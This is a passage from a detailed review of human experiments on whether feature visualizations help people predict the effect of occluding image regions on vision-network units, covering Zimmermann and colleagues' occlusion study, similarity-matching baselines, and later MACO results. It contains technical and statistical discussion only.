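A more serious weakness is that only participants with references had to pass the practice, which could have inflated the measured gain over the no-reference group.

Guessers can explain at most a small part of the gain. On the same assumptions as before, about one in six people in the no-reference group would be guessers, compared with one in twenty in the other groups. Removing them would raise accuracy to about 62% without references and 68% with feature visualizations, reducing the gain from seven points to six. Guessers could explain the entire gain only if they made up about two in five people in the no-reference group, but then far more people would have failed the checks in the other conditions.

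Nobody knows how much honest participants differ in ability at the task. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a practice requirement that removed the weakest fifth would raise a group's average by a little under two points. Participants who had to repeat the practice also received extra trials with feedback, which may have helped them learn the task.

People can also drop out by choice. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that participants in online studies often quit before the end, and that dropout rates vary systematically between conditions. The remaining groups may therefore not be comparable, even if researchers assigned people to them at random. Sessions with references took almost twice as long as those without, which gave participants more opportunity to quit. Participants with references also earned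 more per hour, about $17.70 compared with about $12.

The authors, who were not subject to exclusion rules, gained the same seven points from feature visualizations, but some of that gain may come from their growing familiarity with the photographs. Both versions of the comparison therefore likely overstate the benefit, for different reasons. A cleaner design would give everyone the same practice and checks before randomly assigning them to conditions.

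Although the feature visualization and natural image groups had identical checks, these may have been harder for one group to pass. People practised with the kind of reference they would see later, so if feature visualizations made the practice harder, the people who passed with them would have been more able. That would bias the comparison in favour of feature visualizations, but they still did not beat natural images.

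## How do people choose without an explanation, and what makes a trial easy?

People who saw no reference images still chose the right copy 60% of the time, probably because they could guess from the photograph that covering a dog affects a unit more than covering a patch of sky. Sky has few edges, textures or shapes for a unit to respond to, and a network trained to label objects has many units that respond to parts of objects.

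Common sense is of limited help, because what looks important to a person may not matter to the network. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the mistakes of people and sixteen ImageNet-trained networks at naming objects. For line drawings, and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people and networks agreed barely more than expected by chance on which images were hard. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns whole networks and unusual images, but it gives some reason to expect that people will often guess wrong about a single unit.

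### Four rules that ignore the unit

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how accurate such guesses can be by applying four simple rules to the same 180 query pairs that participants saw. None of the rules uses the reference images or any information about the unit.

| Rule | Choose the copy whose square... | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | is further from the centre of the photograph | 49% |
| Primary object | hides less of the most prominent object | 63 ± 1% |
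| Variance | hides the more uniform patch | 63% |
| Saliency | hides the patch that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

The centre rule, which relies on photographers' tendency to put the main object in the middle, did no better than chance. Objects are not always in the middle, and many units respond to textures or colours that can appear anywhere.

For the variance rule, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the pixels under each square, which is low for blue sky and high for a face or a pile of gravel. They then chose the copy with the lower value. This rule doesn't involve recognizing objects, yet it scored as well as the rule that requires people to find the main object. This may be because the early layers mostly detect features such as stripes and textures, which are more likely to appear in a busy patch than a plain one.

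To estimate where people look, the saliency rule uses *DeepGaze IIE* (2021), a model by Linardos, Kümmerer and colleagues that maps how likely a viewer is to look at each point in a photograph. The researchers added up the probabilities inside each square and chose the copy with the lower total. An earlier model in the series, *DeepGaze II* (2016), predicts gaze from the internal features of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. A gaze model built like this may be sensitive to some of the same patterns as InceptionV1, so 61% may overstate what people would achieve by covering whatever they find less eye-catching.

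The differences between the three better rules are too small to rank them reliably. With 180 photographs, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so another random set of photographs could easily change the rules' order. The ±1 on the primary-object rule covers only the variation from coin flips, which the researchers used when they couldn't decide which copy to choose.

### Why the object rule has two scores

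Three of the authors applied the primary-object rule by hand. For each pair, they marked the copy that left more of the most prominent object visible and rated their confidence. In 58 of the 180 trials, their confidence was very low, for example because the photograph had no main object. The researchers replaced the choices in these trials with random ones, repeated this many times and averaged the results.

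Those 58 trials pull the score towards 50%, because guessing gets only about 29 of them right. A score of 63% requires about 113 correct answers in total, so the other 84 must come from the 122 trials with a clearer object, a success rate of 69%. So when a photograph has a main object, keeping it visible is a fairly good strategy, even for someone who knows nothing about the unit.

The paper's appendix gives a higher score for the same rule, 70 ± 2%, based on a majority vote of the three labellers. The 63% is an average of their separate scores, whereas a vote lets two people overrule a mistake by the third. If each person is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

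p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.63, the formula gives 69%, close to the reported figure. The close match is partly luck, because three people looking at the same dog will not make fully independent mistakes. But the formula shows how a vote can add several points without anyone learning anything about the unit. The lower score includes one person's doubts and slips in applying the rule, and the vote removes much of that noise.

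The vote beat the crowdworkers who saw feature visualizations, who averaged 67%, but the gap is within the margin of error. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the vote pools three judgements while the crowdworkers answered individually. Three participants who were each right 67% of the time would reach about 74% in a vote if their mistakes were independent. For a single person, the better comparison is 67% with feature visualizations against 63% for the rule, from which Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the added benefit of visualizations appears limited.

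The two expert participants, who were also labellers, scored 62% in the no-reference condition. They would get about the same score by keeping the main object visible and guessing when there was no main object. So a score in the high sixties, taken alone, is poor evidence that a participant understood the unit.

### Do participants follow these rules?

Accuracy can't show which rule people follow, if any, because the variance and saliency rules are almost equally accurate. But the two rules lead to different choices in about a third of the trials. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare participants' choices with each other and with those of the rules.

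Suppose two participants each get 12 of the 18 trials right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we'd expect both to be right in 8 trials (two thirds of 12) and both to be wrong in 2 (a third of 6). They would therefore make the same choice in 10 trials by chance. If they actually make the same choice in 14, they have 4 more agreements than expected, out of a possible 8 more, and kappa is

κ = (14 − 10)/(18 − 10) = 0.5

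Geirhos and colleagues calculate chance agreement this way, from the two accuracies. If chance agreement were instead set at half of the trials, kappa would be 0.56 in this example. If the published kappas use the two accuracies, people who saw feature visualizations agreed with each other slightly more than their accuracy alone would explain. They were the least consistent group under either method.

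The table gives the average kappa within each group of crowdworkers and between each group and three of the rules. The researchers left out the primary-object rule because so many trials had no clear answer.

| Reference images | Each other | Saliency rule | Variance rule | Centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Natural exemplars | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
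| Mixed | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Blurred | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

People were evidently not just keeping the centre visible, since their agreement with that rule is close to zero in every group. The saliency rule matches people's choices best in every group, and the highest agreement in the table, 0.40, is between this rule and people who saw natural exemplars. In each group, people agreed more with the saliency rule than with each other. This can happen because a computer applies the rule without lapses of attention, whereas lapses by either person can reduce the agreement between two people.

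Similar choices don't prove that people simply chose the copy with the more eye-catching part visible. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar choices are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, a participant who has worked out that a unit responds to dogs will choose the copy with the dog visible, but so will one who just finds dogs eye-catching.

The saliency rule is right in 61% of trials, so someone who answered every trial correctly would agree with it 61% of the time. People with natural exemplars agreed with it in 70% of trials or slightly more. They therefore favoured the eye-catching part more often than they should have, and some of their mistakes were probably in trials where the unit responded to something less conspicuous. People without references agreed with the rule in about two thirds of trials, so seeing nine photographs that strongly activate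 the unit does not seem to have made people rely less on their ordinary sense of what matters in a picture.

People with feature visualizations matched the saliency rule in roughly 65% of trials, closer to the 61% of a perfectly informed person. It is more likely that they were following their own differing interpretations of hard-to-read images than that the synthetic images directed them towards less obvious causes. If the images had done that on a large scale, these participants should have been more accurate than the others, or at least more consistent with each other. These kappas are also quite uncertain, by around 0.07 either way for this group's agreement with the rule.

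Salience and correctness may also overlap because the network learned to use the important parts of images. Zimmermann and colleagues remark in a footnote that the result could be taken as confirmation of this. To the extent that the network did learn this, people using common sense will do well on the task, and an explanation can improve their performance less.

### Easy and hard units

Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image. For most of the 18 units, it was close to 50% or moderately above. A few units were much easier, including one in the pooling branch of layer 8. For one unit in the pooling branch of layer 2, accuracy was clearly below 50%.

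The paper shows example trials from both of these units. The easy unit seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black. The photographs that activate it are diverse, but the colours stand out in both the reference images and the photographs to be covered. A participant can notice the pattern, find it in the new photograph and choose the copy that still shows it. For the hard unit, neither the reference images nor the photographs to be covered make it clear what the unit responds to.

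A participant may thus fail a trial because they can't tell what the references have in common, or because they have a good idea of it but can't find it in the photograph. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two failures. The visualizations are at fault if people can't make sense of them, but even a perfect explanation might not help much when people understand the feature and it is spread thinly over the whole photograph.

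People guessing at random would be right about half the time, so participants, who scored below 50% on the layer 2 unit, must have tended to make the same wrong choices. Perhaps they kept a conspicuous object visible when the unit was responding to a texture in the background. An explanation should help most with a unit like this, because it would correct a mistaken guess. But each unit was tested on only ten photographs, so a few misleading ones could have had a large effect.

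For most units, accuracy was fairly similar across the five conditions. A unit may therefore be easy because common sense works for it, rather than because its reference images help.

A few units were exceptions. A shorter version of the paper mentions differences of about 20 points between having and not having references for these units, and treats this as a sign that participants used the information. That may be right, but luck alone would produce around three differences of 20 points or more. Each condition has 50 answers per unit, so the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 10 points, and 18 units with four kinds of reference give 72 such comparisons.

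It is hard to say whether later layers are easier in general, because the experiment included only one unit per branch in each layer. Differences in difficulty could come from the layer or from the peculiarities of the unit. In the appendix, the difficult, intermediate and easy examples from the pooling branch come from layers 3, 7 and 8 respectively, which fits the idea that people recognise object parts more easily than textures.

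### Hand-picked units

People did better on the units that the researchers had picked by hand for the catch trials. These units came from layers 5, 7 and 8. The researchers counted answers from everyone who had passed the other checks, including people who failed the catch trials, because excluding them would have guaranteed high accuracy.

The two first authors started with units from the appendix of Olah and colleagues' article and from their own earlier experiments, including pooling units they had already classed as interpretable. They generated all 20 image sets for each candidate unit and kept the units and sets that looked easiest. As a result, both the unit and the photograph in these trials were unusually clear.

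These results show that people understood the task and could do it when the feature was obvious. Seeing only such units would be misleading, because it would suggest that people can predict the effects of covering part of a photograph quite reliably, and on randomly chosen units they mostly can't.

### Photographs and activation differences

Accuracy also varied a lot between photographs for the same unit. Some of this variation is noise, because only five people in each condition judged each photograph. Even if every photograph were equally hard and people had a 67% chance of being right, about one in five photographs would get two or fewer correct answers.

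The relative activation difference, which measures how far apart the two copies' activations are, has a more systematic influence. Zimmermann and colleagues expected trials with larger differences to be easier, and on the whole they were. Suppose the unit responds to grass. If the whole photograph is a lawn, the square, which covers about 16% of the image, removes roughly the same amount of grass wherever it is. The two copies will have almost the same activation, and the correct answer will depend on small details that nobody could be expected to predict. If the photograph shows a single tuft of grass on bare ground, one square can hide nearly all of it and the other can leave it untouched.

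The researchers measured the relationship between activation difference and accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if sorting the photographs by activation difference also sorts them by accuracy, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In the pooling branch it ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the condition. In the 3-by-3 branch it never exceeded 0.24.

The reason for the gap between the branches is unclear. Each correlation mixes photographs from nine different units, so one or two unusual units can strongly affect it. Both the easy yellow-black unit and the hard unit below 50% belong to the pooling branch. If the easy unit also tends to have large activation differences and the hard one small differences, those two alone could produce much of that branch's correlation. Comparing photographs within each unit would avoid this problem, but the results would be very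 noisy with only ten photographs per unit.

In the pooling branch, the correlation also appeared when people had no references. Large differences therefore seem to make common-sense guesses more accurate, presumably because these trials often show a prominent object against an empty background. So when people with feature visualizations do well on trials with large differences, the visualizations may not be the reason.

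### What the average hides

An average of 67% could describe very different situations. For example, if people scored 95% on three units, 35% on one and 63% on the other fourteen, the average would be 67%, but on most units they would do no better than the simple rules.

The seven-point gain over the no-reference group could be just as uneven. Feature visualizations might add seven points for every unit, or they might add 20 points for a third of the units and almost nothing for the rest. The second possibility would be more useful to researchers, provided they could tell in advance which units would benefit. The standard error is about 10 points per unit, which is too large to tell the two possibilities apart. Halving it would take four times as many participants, or about 200 per condition.

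Averaging also gives every trial the same weight, even when the difference in activation is tiny. For example, the two versions of the dog photograph from earlier have relative activation differences of 0.55 and 0.05. A participant who gets only the first right has an accuracy of 50%, the same as expected from guessing, despite correctly predicting the much larger effect. Weighted by activation difference, the score would be 0.55/0.60, or 92%. Weighting would probably raise the no-reference group's score too, at least in the pooling branch, so it would not necessarily make feature visualizations look more useful. But it would better measure whether people can predict the changes that affect a unit most.

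## What does predicting an intervention measure that matching similar images does not?

In the occlusion study, photographs and feature visualizations helped people equally. In an earlier experiment, Borowski and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, asked people which of two different photographs would activate a unit more. People did much better with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations. The two tasks look similar on screen, but doing well on them takes different kinds of knowledge.

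### The similarity-matching task

In the earlier task, the participant sees two query photographs between nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. One query photograph comes from near the top of the unit's ranking of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the other from the bottom. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly, and then learns whether they were right.

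Both sets of reference images are photographs in the natural condition and optimised images in the synthetic condition. The researchers made the weakly activating synthetic images by running the optimiser to minimise the activation instead of maximising it.

In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units of InceptionV1 in every condition. They were right in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural exemplars and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations. With natural exemplars, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, they were close to chance, because common sense is little help in guessing whether a photograph of a dog or one of a bus activates an unknown unit more strongly.

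A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, tested whether the result depended on who took part and how many references they saw. The ten experts and 13 lay participants did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). With a single strongly activating reference, people scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. They also scored higher with photographs in the two intermediate arrangements.

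Choosing units by hand made little difference either. The researchers had picked nine of the 45 units in the first experiment because those nine seemed easy to interpret. People did slightly better on them, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the photograph and synthetic-image conditions (p = 0.035), not for photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18) alone.

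Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the task on Mechanical Turk with one unit from each of the nine layers. They recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. Crowdworkers scored 84 ± 3% with natural exemplars and 65 ± 3% with feature visualizations, a difference about twice as large as in the laboratory.

All nine of these units were also among the 18 in the occlusion study, and the participants came from the same website, so the scores are reasonably comparable:

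| Task | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matching | 84% | 65% | close to 50% (laboratory only) |
| Occlusion prediction | 67% | 67% | 60% |

The score with feature visualizations hardly changed between the tasks, while the score with natural exemplars fell by 17 points. But guessing without references is more accurate in the occlusion task than in the matching task, so the benefit of natural exemplars shrank from roughly 34 points to 7, and the benefit of feature visualizations from roughly 15 points to 7.

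### Which cues give the right answer

Two photographs usually differ in many ways, including their subject, colours, background and lighting. In the matching task, a participant can use any of these differences that correlates with high activation, even if it doesn't affect the unit.

Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and dogs are often photographed on grass. Say that 60% of the photographs that activate the unit strongly contain grass, and 10% of those that activate it weakly do. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects grass will pick the photograph with grass in it, and will guess if both or neither have any. If p and q are the two proportions, this participant's expected accuracy is

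1/2 + (p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 75%

So someone who wrongly believes that grass causes the unit to activate still scores fairly well on the matching task. In Pearl's terms, the task tests knowledge of an association, and grass is associated with the unit's activation.

In the occlusion task, both options are copies of the same photograph, so both contain the lawn, and they differ only in what the square hides. A participant who believes the unit responds to grass will choose the copy that hides the dog and leaves the grass visible, which is the wrong choice. The belief that gave 75% accuracy in the matching task can therefore push accuracy below 50% in the occlusion task.

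A computer program can do the matching task using nothing but the resemblance between images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a model trained to reproduce human judgements of how similar two images look. Write q₊ and q₋ for the strongly and weakly activating query photographs, E₊ and E₋ for the two sets of references, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The program calculates

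D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

and converts D into a probability of choosing correctly. The larger D is, the more clearly each photograph belongs with its own set.

The program chooses without using the unit and has only one adjustable number. Across units, its scores with natural exemplars have a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest for people, and new participants found the first group easy and the second hard.

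This doesn't prove that people solve the task by overall resemblance, because they may look for a specific feature, and photographs that share a clear feature also tend to look alike. But a high score evidently doesn't require knowing what causes the activation. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) say this type of task measures "visual coherence", meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in the images that activate a unit most strongly and find it in new ones. They used a separate calculation, with no human participants, to assess how much a unit matters to the network's decisions.

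When Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph and could not explain how they had done it. For one unit, eyes appear in both the strongly and the weakly activating synthetic references, so a frog with prominent eyes could plausibly match either set. Eight out of ten people still answered correctly.

### The dog-eye unit in both tasks

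The hypothetical unit that responds to dog eyes shows that the occlusion task can require more of participants than matching similar images, though not in every case. Participants who see natural exemplars might believe the unit responds to whole dog faces, snouts or grass, whereas feature visualizations are supposed to show that it responds only to the eyes.

The table compares these four beliefs on one matching trial and two occlusion trials. The choices in the matching trial are a photograph of a dog on a lawn and one of a bus in a street. Both occlusion trials use the photograph of the dog.

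| The participant thinks the unit responds to... | Dog on a lawn, or bus? | Cover the eyes, or the lawn? | Cover the eyes, or the snout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog eyes | Right | Right | Right |
| Dog faces | Right | Right | Guesses |
| Snouts | Right | Guesses | Wrong |
| Grass | Right | Wrong | Guesses |

Everyone passes the matching trial. The trial that changes the lawn identifies the participant who thinks the unit responds to grass, but it can't distinguish someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes from someone who thinks it responds to the whole face. Only the trial that changes the snout can make that distinction, which feature visualizations are supposed to reveal.

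The occlusion study includes trials like the last one only by chance. For an eye unit, the square that leaves the activation highest could cover the snout, but it could also cover the lawn or the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how often it covered something that a participant might have mistaken for the cause.

Suppose this happened in one trial out of five, and that everyone interpreted their references perfectly. Participants who thought the unit responds to eyes would score 100%. Those who thought it responds to faces would get four fifths of the trials right and guess on the rest, scoring 90% on average. Feature visualizations would then have an advantage of only ten points, and it would be smaller in practice because real participants often can't tell what the references show.

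A stricter experiment would deliberately put one square on the real cause and the other on the misleading part, much as the researchers did for the bird-and-dog example in their instructions. Doing this for 180 photographs would require a good guess about what each unit responds to and what people might confuse it with, which is hard for units that nobody understands.

### Getting the answer by elimination

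The weakly activating references give the matching task another weakness. A few participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said they sometimes used elimination, choosing one photograph because the other clearly belonged with the weak references. They could do this without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the weak references show corn. One of the two query photographs also shows corn, so the participant picks the other one, having learned only that the unit is not a corn detector.

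To measure how much this matters, the researchers ranked 50,000 images by how strongly each activated the unit. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from around rank 25,000. These middle-ranked images should reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so people who relied on understanding the unit should have scored about 50%.

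Participants scored 60.0% for units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network (62 participants, 2,480 trials). For units of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another, participants scored 53.6% (46 participants, 1,840 trials). The 95% confidence intervals, 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32, both exclude 50%.

The formula for D shows how elimination can work. If the references in E₊ are uninformative, both query photographs resemble them about equally, and the two terms containing E₊ cancel. What remains is

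D ≈ s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)

This is positive whenever the weak query photograph looks more like the weak references than the other photograph does. Borowski and colleagues could not have detected the problem from the score of about 50% in their no-reference condition, because that condition also removed the weak references.

The researchers plausibly attribute the remaining accuracy to elimination, but the control measures only the accuracy itself. A further condition with uninformative images on both sides would show whether accuracy falls to 50%.

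### How the control reversed a ranking

The leftover accuracy matters when researchers use the matching task to compare networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine networks this way. With natural exemplars, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which suggested that ResNet-50 was slightly easier to interpret.

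Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's score in the control from its original score. The difference is 23 points for ResNet-50 (83 − 60.0) and about 27 for ViT-B/32 (26.4 from the rounded figures), so the transformer's adjusted score is higher. They conclude that raw scores from this task are not comparable between networks.

That conclusion is sound, because the two baselines differ by more than six points. The new ranking is less secure, since it depends on subtraction being the right correction. A network with a baseline of 60% has only 40 points left to gain, while one with a baseline of 53.6% has 46.4. As shares of what was left to gain, the results are

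ResNet-50: 23/40 = 57.5%

ViT-B/32: 26.4/46.4 = 56.9%

The networks are tied on this measure, which applies the same correction for guessing as before but uses the measured baseline instead of 50%. This correction is the more natural one if people either understand a unit or fall back on elimination. Chance could also explain much of the reversal. The lead of 3.4 points after subtraction is barely larger than the roughly 3-point margin of error from the two baselines alone, and the original scores add more uncertainty.

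The occlusion task prevents this kind of elimination. It has no weak references, and both options come from the same photograph, so neither can belong to a different group of images. Its baseline of 60% is high, but the 2021 study measured it on the same query pairs, so readers can take it into account.

### Why did natural exemplars lose their lead?

Several differences between the tasks could explain why photographs clearly beat feature visualizations in one and only equalled them in the other.

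The most obvious possibility is that people can rely more on resemblance in the matching task than in the occlusion task. In the matching task, the natural exemplars and the options are all photographs, so people can easily compare their colour, texture and subject. Feature visualizations look unlike any photograph, so people have to interpret them first. In the occlusion task, both copies come from the same photograph, so their overall resemblance to the references is much less useful for choosing between them.

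Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that this gives natural exemplars an unfair advantage. They replied that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, so a test should use them. They added that researchers often present feature visualizations as better because they are free from the constraints of real photographs. This is a good defence of the matching task as a test of usefulness, but it doesn't make the task a test of causal knowledge, because resemblance can help people predict activations without revealing their cause.

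The weak references could also have contributed. It is probably easier to recognise that a photograph belongs with nine other photographs than with nine strange synthetic images, so elimination may have helped the natural group more. The advantage of natural exemplars grew from eight or nine points with one strong reference to 19 points with nine strong and nine weak ones, although the larger number of images may explain some of that growth. Weak references can't fully explain the advantage, because people also did better with photographs when they saw only strongly activating references. Colin and colleagues ran their control with photographs only, so nobody knows how well elimination works with synthetic references.

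A third possibility is that natural exemplars kept some of their lead in the occlusion task, but the task was too hard for that lead to show. The two options in the matching task come from opposite ends of the unit's range, whereas the two in the occlusion task are copies of one photograph and may produce nearly the same activation. A smaller difference in activation can make the choice much harder. In the 2023 study of nine networks, the researchers also tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme query photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with natural exemplars fell sharply, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance.

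The benefit of natural exemplars shrank to about a fifth between the two tasks, from 34 points to 7. If the benefit of feature visualizations had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have fallen from 15 points to 3, and people would have scored 63% with them, but they scored 67%. We would then expect natural exemplars to lead by only four points, which is the lead the two authors had and is too small for the occlusion study to detect reliably.

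Feature visualizations may convey something about causes, which is the explanation most favourable to them. Natural exemplars would then have lost the benefit of resemblance, and feature visualizations would have caught up by showing people which part of the photograph mattered. If so, the mixed group should have done best because they saw both kinds of image. Their unremarkable score is some evidence against this explanation.

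None of these experiments tested the explanations against each other. A new experiment could use pairs of different photographs whose activations are as close together as those of the two covered copies. If natural exemplars still clearly outperformed feature visualizations on such pairs, difficulty could not be the main reason for the change. Adding weak references to the occlusion task would test the role of elimination. Running the image-similarity program on the covered copies would show how well matching similar images still works on that task.

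### Is occlusion prediction still a kind of matching?

The two tasks are more similar than they may seem. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the occlusion task as identifying what the references have in common and then choosing the copy in which it is more visible. In the second step, participants compare images, much as they do in the matching task. They can complete both steps without thinking about causes or what would happen if something changed.

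How participants arrive at their beliefs may not matter much, since the occlusion task is meant to test whether the references give people beliefs that correctly predict the effect of covering something. The more serious problem is that some false beliefs predict the effect just as well as true ones. If a unit responds to the fur on a dog's forehead, a participant who thinks it responds to eyes will usually still choose correctly, because a square of this size that hides the forehead will often hide the eyes too. The task can expose a mistaken belief only when the supposed cause and the real one are far enough apart in the photograph. It therefore tests whether people know where the important part is more directly than whether they know what it is.

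Participants could also have succeeded just by matching the subjects of the photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the natural exemplars seldom had the same ImageNet label as the covered photograph, but this doesn't rule out matching by broader subject, because many of the 1,000 labels make fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. If the covered photograph showed one breed and the nine exemplars showed nine others, they would count as having no overlap, although any participant would see that they all show dogs. For their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues sorted the 1,000 labels into 559 broader classes. Repeating the count with these classes would show how often participants could have used the strategy "keep the dog visible". That strategy would sometimes be reasonable, since some units do respond to dogs, but it would only require recognising the subject of the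 photographs.

The forced choice also makes the task easier than counterfactual simulation, in which people have to come up with a change themselves. One of the two squares is always the most damaging one possible, so participants only have to compare two places, not search the photograph for the part that matters.

Asking participants to choose between two squares can hide their mistakes. The participant who believes the dog-eye unit responds to snouts has no basis for choosing between a square over the eyes and one over the lawn, and will be right half the time by luck. If asked instead to place one square where it would lower the activation most, they would put it on the snout, which would reveal the mistake.

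Researchers could score such an answer by dividing the drop in activation that the participant's square causes by the largest drop that one square could cause. For example, if the activation is 10 for the uncovered photograph and 4 with the best-placed square, a square over the snout that lowers it to 9 would score (10 − 9)/(10 − 4), or about 17%. The baseline for guessing would no longer be 50%, and near misses would get partial credit. The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues is a step toward this because it asks people to click where they expect a feature to appear in a new image, although a click predicts a location rather than the effect of a change.

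## Do the findings hold for other networks and newer visualizations?

The 2021 study tested one network, InceptionV1, and one feature visualization method, published by Olah and colleagues in 2017. Researchers have since developed methods that produce clearer images and tried them on other networks. Four later studies asked people to use such images to identify which part of a photograph matters to a network. Each study also changed the task, so their scores can't be compared directly with the 67% and 60% from 2021.

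### Why class scores needed a different occluder

Fel and colleagues came closest to repeating the occlusion-prediction task when they tested a method called MACO in 2023. MACO treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs, and lets the optimiser change only how the waves line up. In one version, a mask also fades out the parts of the image that had little influence during the optimisation.

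The study covered two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT). All 19 units came from the output layer, so each was the score for a named class, such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot", and should respond to that class. The 2021 study used only channels inside the network, and nobody knows in advance what such a channel responds to.

This made the original task too easy. In a pilot with 42 participants, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in 2021, one where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. The second square often landed on the background, so they could just choose the copy in which the main object was still visible. If people either know an answer or guess it, they knew it in about two thirds of trials, which left little room for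 an explanation to help. In 2021, choosing the copy with the main object visible gave the right answer only 63% of the time.

For the main experiment, the researchers moved the second square onto an object of a different class in the same photograph, or onto a different part of the same object. The correct answer did not change, because the first square still gave the lowest activation of any position. But the two copies became more alike. If p′ is the new position of the second square, the relative activation difference is

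d′ = [a(O(x, p′)) − a(x_min)] / a(x)

This difference cannot be larger than the original one, because the old position gave the highest activation. The trials became harder because participants could no longer work out the answer from the background and may have had to predict a smaller effect.

The new placement is still better for testing explanations because the participant has to know which of two plausible things matters to the unit, as in the bird-and-dog example from the 2021 instructions. But someone has to judge what counts as another object or part, whereas the 2021 rule was fully automatic.

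### Does the 2017 method help on these networks?

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. One group saw visualizations made with the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the mask, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no references. Participants with references saw four synthetic images per unit, compared with nine in 2021. Everyone did 57 trials, one for each combination of class and network, and never saw the same photograph twice.

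All four groups did six practice trials with feedback and had the same exclusion rule. This avoids a weakness of the 2021 study, in which only people with references had to pass the practice trials.

The exclusion rule may also have removed mistakes that should count in the results. Fel and colleagues left out 17 people for scoring significantly below chance, which in 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. Even if all 191 participants had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so most of the 17 probably made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. They may have misread the question, but they may also have misunderstood which object to keep visible, and that second kind of mistake should count. Fel and colleagues do not report how many of the 17 came from each group, so it is unclear which group's average the exclusions raised most.

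The researchers compared the groups by their odds of being right. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 60% accuracy means odds of 1.5, or three right answers for every two wrong ones. Their analysis gives differences in log odds, and raising e to the power of such a difference gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if people without references scored 60%, a figure borrowed from the 2021 study for illustration.

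| Compared with no references | Log-odds difference | Odds ratio | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

The figure for the 2017 method follows from the others, since MACO with the mask beat the condition without references by 0.69 and the 2017 method by 0.43.

Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2017 method and no references. They conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and that the 2017 method does not. Their results support the claim about MACO much better than the claim about the 2017 method. If the standard error is the same as for the other comparisons (0.13), the odds ratio for the 2017 method is between 1.0 and 1.7, allowing two standard errors either way.

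In the 2021 study, the rise from 60% to 67% corresponded to an odds ratio of 1.35. The two studies therefore found almost the same benefit, although only one result was statistically significant. Fel and colleagues compared six pairs of groups and corrected for the multiple comparisons, which is good practice but makes a small benefit harder to detect.

The evidence for MACO is much stronger. People did better with either version than with no references (p < 0.0001), and better than with the 2017 method. The mask did not help; people did slightly better without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Blurring the less important parts of natural exemplars had not helped in 2021 either.

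Participants did worst on ViT. Their odds of being right were 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that ViT is harder to interpret. But they assume that the gap between networks is the same in every group, including the people who saw no visualizations. The covered photographs may simply have been harder to judge for ViT.

The researchers also tried an analysis that let the benefit of each visualization method differ between networks. It did almost equally well on a measure that balances fit against complexity (11,482 compared with 11,481, where lower is better), so it is unclear whether MACO helps as much with ViT as with ResNet50.

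### What did people learn from MACO?

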